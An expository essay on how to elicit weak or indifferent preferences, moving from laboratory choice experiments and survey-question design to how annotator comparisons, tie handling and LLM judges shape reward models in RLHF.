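A forced choice records indifference as a preference. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) measured how often that could happen. In a laboratory in St Andrews, 138 people saw 50 menus with two to four items each, drawn from a set of six. Each item was a pair of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants, and people could choose as many items from a menu as they liked.

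The payments gave participants a reason to answer honestly. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random. Anyone who had chosen only some of that menu's items now picked one item to keep, and also received £2.40 if it was among their earlier choices or £1.20 if it was not. Anyone who had chosen everything received £2.40 and a random item. Choosing everything was therefore safe only for people who didn't mind which item they got.

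When a menu had two items, people chose both 16% of the time. Gerasimou analysed the 100 people whose choices fitted a ranking if at most 15 of their 50 choices were ignored. Of these, 83 were indifferent between at least two items, and the average across all 100 people was 3.3 indifferent pairs out of a possible 15. A forced-choice survey would have recorded a preference for each of those pairs. Some of the pairs may have been incomparable rather than equally good, but Gerasimou's analysis assumes that people can rank everything, so it counts every double choice as indifference.

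Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti looked for incomparability more directly, by letting people leave gambles unranked. About 40% of participants did so, though not often, and people contradicted themselves more when they had to choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) offered people real goods and let some of them pay a small cost to put off the decision. Those who could put it off made more consistent choices than those who had to choose every time. This may be partly because they put off the hard choices, but that still helps a program that would otherwise have learned from those choices.

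Forcing a choice can also change which option wins. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson showed in 2003 that when people may choose nothing, the options that lose the most support are those people fall back on when they are unsure, such as a compromise between two extremes or a product that is average in every respect. An unsure person's forced answer is therefore biased toward such options, and averaging repeated answers will not remove the bias.

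Gerasimou's experiment offers some evidence against the usual objection to a "neither" button, which is that it invites people to stop thinking. Only three of the original 141 participants chose every item in every menu, and Gerasimou left them out of the analysis. Most of the others chose everything at least once, but typically in only a couple of menus. Choosing both items from a pair also took longer than choosing one (7.6 seconds against 5.8), which suggests that people weren't doing it as a shortcut, although ticking a second box takes some time.

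However, people whose choices were less consistent tended to choose more items, so some of them may have been avoiding a decision. The conditions also discouraged rushing, because money was at stake and participants had to wait at least fifty minutes to collect their reward. Susan, who is late for a ceremony, would have a strong reason to press "neither" just to save time.

Even so, it is usually better to include the "neither" button. The algorithm can work around a missing answer more easily than a wrong one, and a preference that Susan invents to get past the question is likely to be wrong. The robot can also check for misuse of the button by occasionally showing her the clean shirt and the stained one. If she presses "neither" for those too, she has probably stopped reading.

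### How the question looks on the screen

In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012), 32 people tried eight ways of stating their preferences about holidays. Each holiday combined one of three locations, one of three types of accommodation and one of three types of activity, which makes 27 holidays. Sorting all 27 was the method people disliked most and found the most work. They found it easy to rate or order single values, such as "Alps" or "hotel", and liked doing so well enough.

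In one method, which was close to a series of swaps, people started from a random holiday, looked at the six that differed from it in one respect, moved to a better one, and continued until they reached their favourite. They then worked down to their least favourite. For 34% of them, the best and worst holidays had a value in common. Someone might love camping on an active holiday in Scandinavia and hate it on a city trip. If they preferred one type of accommodation whatever the rest of the holiday was like, the same type couldn't appear in both the best holiday and the worst.

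Pommeranz and colleagues take this as a sign that some people's preferences for one attribute depend on another, which no other method in the experiment revealed. The result is one of the few pieces of evidence that people have the kind of conditional preferences a CP-net describes. But someone who doesn't care about accommodation would have no reason to change it on the way down, so the true share may be below 34%. On seven-point scales, people also rated changing one thing at a time as more effort than ordering single values (3.0 against 2.0) and as less intuitive (4.9 against 5.6).

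In a second study, 41 people rated songs and pictures of celebrities with a thumb up, a thumb down or a neutral mark, and could then add up to three more levels of detail or move on. They gave the most detail about things they liked (2.1 levels on average) and the least about things they felt neutral about (1.6). Pommeranz and colleagues advise against pressing people for detail in the neutral cases. If a user answers "neither", the robot should therefore normally move on without asking why.

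In a third study, eight people tried four prototypes for stating what they wanted from a job. They liked seeing how their answers changed how well actual job offers fit. Chatting with a virtual agent felt natural to them, but it was slow and didn't let them compare jobs. A study this small can suggest ideas but can't show which design is best. The Dutch health survey's results on shading and highlighting are newer and much stronger evidence about presentation.

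### One question, drafted twice

Suppose the robot wants to know which shirt Susan prefers with a black jacket and white pants. A first draft might be:

> In general, you like red shirts better than white ones, don't you?
> **Yes / No**

A better version is:

> Tonight you are wearing the trench, the large hat, the black jacket, the white pants and the heels. Which shirt would you rather wear with them?
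> **The red one / The white one / I like them equally / I can't decide now**

The words "in general" must be removed because they would make Susan's answer an average over outfits, like that of the customer who said gold but wanted a red Fender. Her answer to the new question fills in one row of a table. The robot lists the shared clothes first so that she doesn't skip them, the way some participants in the Australian health interviews skipped whatever the options had in common.

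"Don't you?" and the yes/no buttons invite agreement, the same problem as in the survey about crime. "Which shirt would you rather wear?" doesn't suggest an answer or make red the subject of the comparison. It also asks Susan to choose instead of reject, which is probably the less noisy task. The robot should still switch the order of the two shirts from one question to the next, since she may start her comparison from whichever she reads first.

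The last two answers keep the robot from recording a preference she doesn't have. They are separate because "I like them equally" is a judgement about the shirts, while "I can't decide now" may reflect only temporary indecision. The robot can ask again another evening if she can't decide, but it shouldn't if she likes them equally.

The new version takes longer to read, which matters if there are dozens of questions and her attention fades. The robot can save her most of that reading by keeping the outfit on the screen and marking what has changed since the last question.

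## How is the same question used to train AI systems?

Language models are programs that write replies to people's requests. Their developers ask thousands of people much the same question about text as Susan's robot asks one person about outfits. A paid annotator reads a request and two replies, then picks the better one. The developers use these picks to train a reward model, a second program that scores any reply, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

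People's choices between replies matter most when nothing else can settle which is better. A program can check the answer to a sum, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that it can't easily check whether a story is engaging.

### Turning picks into scores

If the reward model gives replies a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), it predicts that an annotator will pick a with probability

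P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common basis for training reward models.

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that a is picked over b. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

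Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' picks more probable. The penalty for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 if the annotator picks a and 1.31 if the annotator picks b. Picking a pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, while picking b pushes them together with a force of 0.73. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick a, these forces balance and the scores don't change.

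If a third reply, c, has a score of 0, the model predicts that b will beat c 73% of the time and a will beat c 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared a with c. Susan's robot used transitivity to fill in missing answers in a similar way, but it could infer only which outcome was preferred, not a percentage.

### What the formula takes for granted

A dominance query allows for two outcomes that a person can't compare, but the formula uses numerical scores, which are always either equal or ordered. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. That prediction is the same for an annotator who likes both replies equally, one who can't compare them, and a crowd in which half strongly prefer each reply.

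The formula also assumes that people make more mistakes as the scores get closer. When the scores differ by 3, about 5% of picks go to the lower-scoring reply. When they differ by 0.5, 38% do. This is more realistic than a fixed error rate for close pairs, but it underestimates mistakes for distant ones. At a difference of 10, the formula predicts one wrong pick in about 22,000, and people press the wrong button more often than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted error rate at 5% or more however far apart the scores are.

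The model cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. For the professor who chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, it would give all three places equal scores and predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles, along with differences between annotators, among the ways people violate the model's assumptions.

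Those differences can be invisible in the data. Suppose half of all annotators rank three replies a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. If each annotator compares only one pair, no number of answers will distinguish the two groups of annotators, although asking each person to rank all three replies would do so quickly.

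### "Equal", "can't compare" and "neither"

Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Their annotators watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually answered in three to five seconds. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them.

The program counted "equally good" as half a pick for each clip and discarded "unable to compare". Splitting the pick pulls the two clips' scores together during training, because the average penalty is 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when they are equal. A discarded answer has no effect on the scores. The training data therefore kept indifference and incomparability distinct, even though the reward model had no way to represent the difference.

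The choice between these two treatments of ties may not matter much. *RENEW* (2026), which uses comparisons to train programs that predict how a simulated world will change, tried both in three environments and found a small effect with no consistent direction. However, the answers came from a simulated annotator that declared a tie only when two predictions were exactly equally wrong, while people call things equal for less precise reasons.

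Another option is to predict ties as a third answer. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a person picks a reply only if its advantage is large enough to notice. A number k sets the threshold, and the probability of picking a becomes 1 / (1 + k × exp(r(b) − r(a))). With k = 5, two replies with equal scores tie two thirds of the time. They tie 58% of the time if their scores differ by 1, and only 19% if they differ by 3. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a tie model with k = 5 to train a reward model for videos, because training with the ordinary formula often gives tied videos quite different scores.

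Such a model still treats every tie as a sign that two things are about equally good. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) rejects this interpretation for its own data, where the lack of a verdict may just mean that nothing stood out.

Wang and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA did not let annotators declare a tie. The annotators compared more than 40,000 pairs of replies on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one reply, through "slightly better" for either, to "much better" for the other. They could also choose a seventh option, that neither reply was valid. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers removed a pair if anyone chose that option.

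For each remaining pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three answers closest to one another, discarded the pair if those answers were more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. The scale ran from −3 to 3 without a zero, so the three annotators could favour different replies only if at least one answered −1 and another answered 1. Every such average rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues published these pairs as ties but did not train their reward models on them. Each tie in the data therefore reflects a mild disagreement between annotators, not one person's indifference.

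The strength of preference that annotators report may also depend on which contractor organises the work. Annotators at one contractor mostly chose "better", the middle strength, while those at another more often gave weaker ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its staff to give stronger judgements, although the second also handled different requests, which may have been easier.

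### How often do annotators agree?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of comparisons that still included disagreements between annotators. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred their preferences from the differences between ratings. They called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

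Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The version in the table penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Collection | Answers included | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | All | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three closest for each pair | 0.89 |

Wang and colleagues attribute their high agreement figure, 0.89, to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to filtering. But filtering alone can produce agreement even among random answers. If five people toss coins to choose between two replies, at least three will always match, and keeping only those three answers gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker with six possible answers, but 0.89 is still the agreement among the answers that were kept, not among all the answers given.

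People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to their own past requests to ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same reply in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons. They did so in 74% of cases when they had first called a reply "much better" and in 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference fits the formula's assumption that close pairs produce more errors, but it rests on only 46 strong answers and 29 slight ones. Because of it, the researchers built and tested their reward model on the strong preferences alone.

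### Is disagreement an error?

If disagreement is noise, a majority vote is a sensible way to remove it. Zhang and colleagues labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 diverging pairs from each collection, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
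| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are reasonable differences about what makes a good reply. For example, one person wants a 50-word answer on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and another wants 350 words. The labels are uncertain, since the three researchers who assigned them agreed only moderately (kappa about 0.6). Still, annotator errors would have to be far more common than the labels indicate to justify treating all disagreement as noise.

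An ordinary reward model can't represent disagreement about a reply, so Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts both a reply's average score and how widely people's scores vary. It counts a difference of less than 0.5 between a person's scores for two replies as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose two replies have the same average score and these differences follow a bell curve across people. If the standard deviation of the differences is 1, 38% of people will call the pair a tie and 13% will strongly prefer one reply. If it is 3, 13% will call the pair a tie and 62% will have a strong preference. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split in both cases.

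The new model and an ordinary one both predicted annotators' preferences in MultiPref with 66% accuracy, but the new model was better at finding strongly divisive pairs. Given one such pair and one other pair, it would identify the divisive one 62% of the time. Treating a small difference in an ordinary model's scores as a sign of divisiveness would identify it 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

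Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic question of whether annotators have a preference at all. In ratings from 0 to 100, they found cases where the same person had rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator rated the same greeting and polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, they attributed 25 to the absence of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to annotation in general.

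Their most worrying result comes from a second collection, in which people rated how harmful requests were. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If careless people are also more permissive, their errors won't average out. But part of this link may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't give two ratings 15 points apart and so looks consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model. They also acknowledge that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question about preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

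### Changing the answers to fit the model

Developers usually choose a preference model and hope that annotators' behaviour matches it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change annotators' behaviour to fit the model.

The study used a game in which a van loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared two short stretches of driving. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. One van drives three squares away from it and collects two coins, for a score of −1. The other drives three squares towards it and has a score of −3. The first van has the higher score so far, but it can finish with at most 36 points, while the second can finish with 40, so the second made the better decisions.

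A reward model that adds up the score for each step assumes that people compare the score so far, which the paper calls partial return. A rival model assumes that they compare how good the decisions were, or regret. In this game, this means comparing the best final scores still possible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the rules, then tried to push different groups towards one model or the other. The table shows how often people's answers matched each model, first in a comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

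| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with score so far | Match with best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant scores beside each path | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Trained people to judge by the relevant score | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Gave the same training, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

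In the last row, the comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards judging by the score so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made almost no difference, perhaps because people were already judging that way. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither new wording made people's answers match the model it was meant to favour significantly better.

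The groups in the last three rows are very small. The statistical tests treat several hundred answers from nine or ten people as if they were independent, so one unusual person could have a large influence on the results.

The effect of training is harder to interpret than its size suggests because the trained groups also got a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" A person can answer this arithmetic question correctly without preferring the path. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on the score so far averaged 4.2, and those trained on the best final score averaged 6.3.

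In most of the experiments, the reward models learned from the altered answers led to near-perfect driving more often. The researchers had defined good driving for this game, but an annotator comparing two replies to a request for advice has no such definition to work from. Training could replace the annotator's view with the developer's.

### Models closer to how people choose

The opposite approach is to change the model to fit people. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) did this for choices about which of two patients should get a kidney, in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Their model simplifies each attribute, for example by turning the number of dependents into "some" or "none", then adds up the simplified values and compares the totals. One attribute can also change how the model treats another.

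In the model of one participant's preferences, the years of life a transplant would add mattered only if the patient had no dependents. In a CP-net, the number of dependents would be a parent of life expectancy. The model also gave much more weight to going from no dependents to one than to going from one to two. Logistic regression could show neither pattern because it gives each attribute a fixed weight.

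The gain in accuracy was small. For that participant, the new model predicted 78% of choices and logistic regression predicted 76%. Averaged over 15 people in one study, both reached 90%, and over 40 people in another, the new model reached 90% and logistic regression 89%. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which model describes how people think. Simulated decision-makers provide better evidence because the researchers wrote their rules and could check the model's answer directly, which nobody can do with a real person. For one of these, the model correctly recovered a rule that counted waiting time only above six years.

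*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, addresses a different problem: a choice can depend on what else is on offer. Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris over a trip to London, and both include free coffee. If a second London trip without the coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%. The Bradley–Terry model can't produce this rise because it keeps the ratio between Paris and the original London trip at 70 to 30 whatever else is available, so a third option can only reduce the original London trip's share.

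Their model assumes that people have a stable value for each option but perceive it imprecisely, so they also compare the options attribute by attribute. The inferior London trip makes the other London trip look good by comparison. Exact calculation would be too slow, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it.

In one test, people had chosen the more compact voting district from each pair. The new model was only slightly better than Bradley–Terry at predicting these choices. But when De Peuter and colleagues compared each model's ranking with rankings that people had made separately, the new model put about 81% of pairs in the same order, against 58% for Bradley–Terry. Two models can therefore predict answers about equally well but produce different estimates of what people value.

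The comparison used only six sets of districts, and the new model used prior assumptions that Bradley–Terry lacked. A simpler model that adjusts for context did better on a fourth collection, of choices between cars. De Peuter and colleagues have not applied their model to text. They note that doing so directly would ignore the work of reading and interpreting the replies, which a person comparing two hotels by price and rating doesn't have to do.

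### Replies that differ in one property

Replies have no fixed list of attributes, so they have no exact counterpart to a swap, which changes a single attribute. If an annotator prefers a long, polite and accurate reply to a short, blunt and inaccurate one, the choice doesn't show which property mattered.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a fairly similar question. For each request, the same language model wrote two replies, one with access to facts about the user and one without. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the reply that drew on their personal information 39% of the time and the other reply 42% of the time, and rated the two about the same in the remaining cases. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal information wherever it could, the figures were 35% and 49%.

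The preference also depended on which model had written the replies:

| Model | Preferred the reply with memories | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 60% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 37% | 15% |

This resembles a conditional preference, with the choice of model as the parent. But the two replies came from separate runs, so they could also differ in length, tone and accuracy. For each person, the researchers also selected the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory seemed to make the most difference.

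A closer counterpart to a swap would be to take one finished reply and edit a single property, for instance by inserting a factual error while keeping the length and layout. Developers could also edit something that shouldn't matter, such as the headings, and label the pair a tie, which would bring the two replies' scores closer together. But changing one property of a text usually changes others. Cutting a reply from 350 words to 50 also removes information, so someone who prefers the longer version may want the information rather than the length.

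The effect of wording is easier to isolate, at least in principle. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of harmful requests with the same meaning but different wording. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a rephrased version 0. Across such pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

### When a language model answers instead

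Language models are cheaper than annotators, and developers often use them as judges. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, agreed with the accepted answer on 86% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Predicting what a particular person will like is harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to the user's memories correctly predicted strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose personalised replies much more often than the users did.

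A model trained on other users' picks reached 72.8% accuracy. To build it, the researchers had a language model read examples of picks and propose criteria that might explain them, such as whether a reply made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The language model then scored both replies on each criterion, and the researchers fitted a weight for each criterion using a formula like Bradley–Terry's. Some of the remaining errors come from inconsistency in people's answers. If people repeat a strong preference 74% of the time because each answer is independently noisy, each answer matches their usual preference about 85% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach.

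Judges may also favour whichever reply comes first. If a judge rates reply a 0.3 points above reply b but adds 0.5 to the first reply it reads, it will pick whichever comes first. Averaging the scores from both orders cancels the bonus and leaves a ahead by 0.3. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes judges that do this. People showed little order bias in Wang and colleagues' data, where the average answer was −0.003 on the scale from −3 to 3. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarded against it anyway by giving their program every answer twice, the second time with the two paths reversed.

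When a judge gives two outcomes the same whole-number rating, the scale may simply be too coarse to separate them. *IdeaReward* (2026), which compares ways of scoring research ideas, found that language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave two ideas the same rating in more than 40–60% of comparisons. Its own reward models, which produce decimals, tied less than 2% of the time.

When people disagree about which reply is better, a judge should ideally declare a tie, or at least only a narrow win. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used judging method named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, about as often as when they agreed (73%). When the disagreement was about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge favoured the reply that complied 68% of the time and the other reply 18% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge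 would usually favour compliance in such cases without consulting people about the disagreement.

A language model could also be given a list of preferences a user has already stated and asked whether another preference follows from them, which is a dominance test. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of comparisons among 100 items and asked about pairs that the lists didn't compare directly. Some models classified the order as undetermined when a chain of comparisons settled it. An ordinary program can follow such a chain without error, so it makes sense to use one for that step.

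Programs can choose the questions as well as answer them. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. De Peuter and colleagues simulated an interview by revealing 75 people's recorded answers one at a time, each time choosing the question expected to be most informative. Their model predicted the remaining answers better than the Bradley–Terry model did, from the first question on. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method that selects informative pairs did best when annotations were scarce, but a different method did best when they were almost unlimited.
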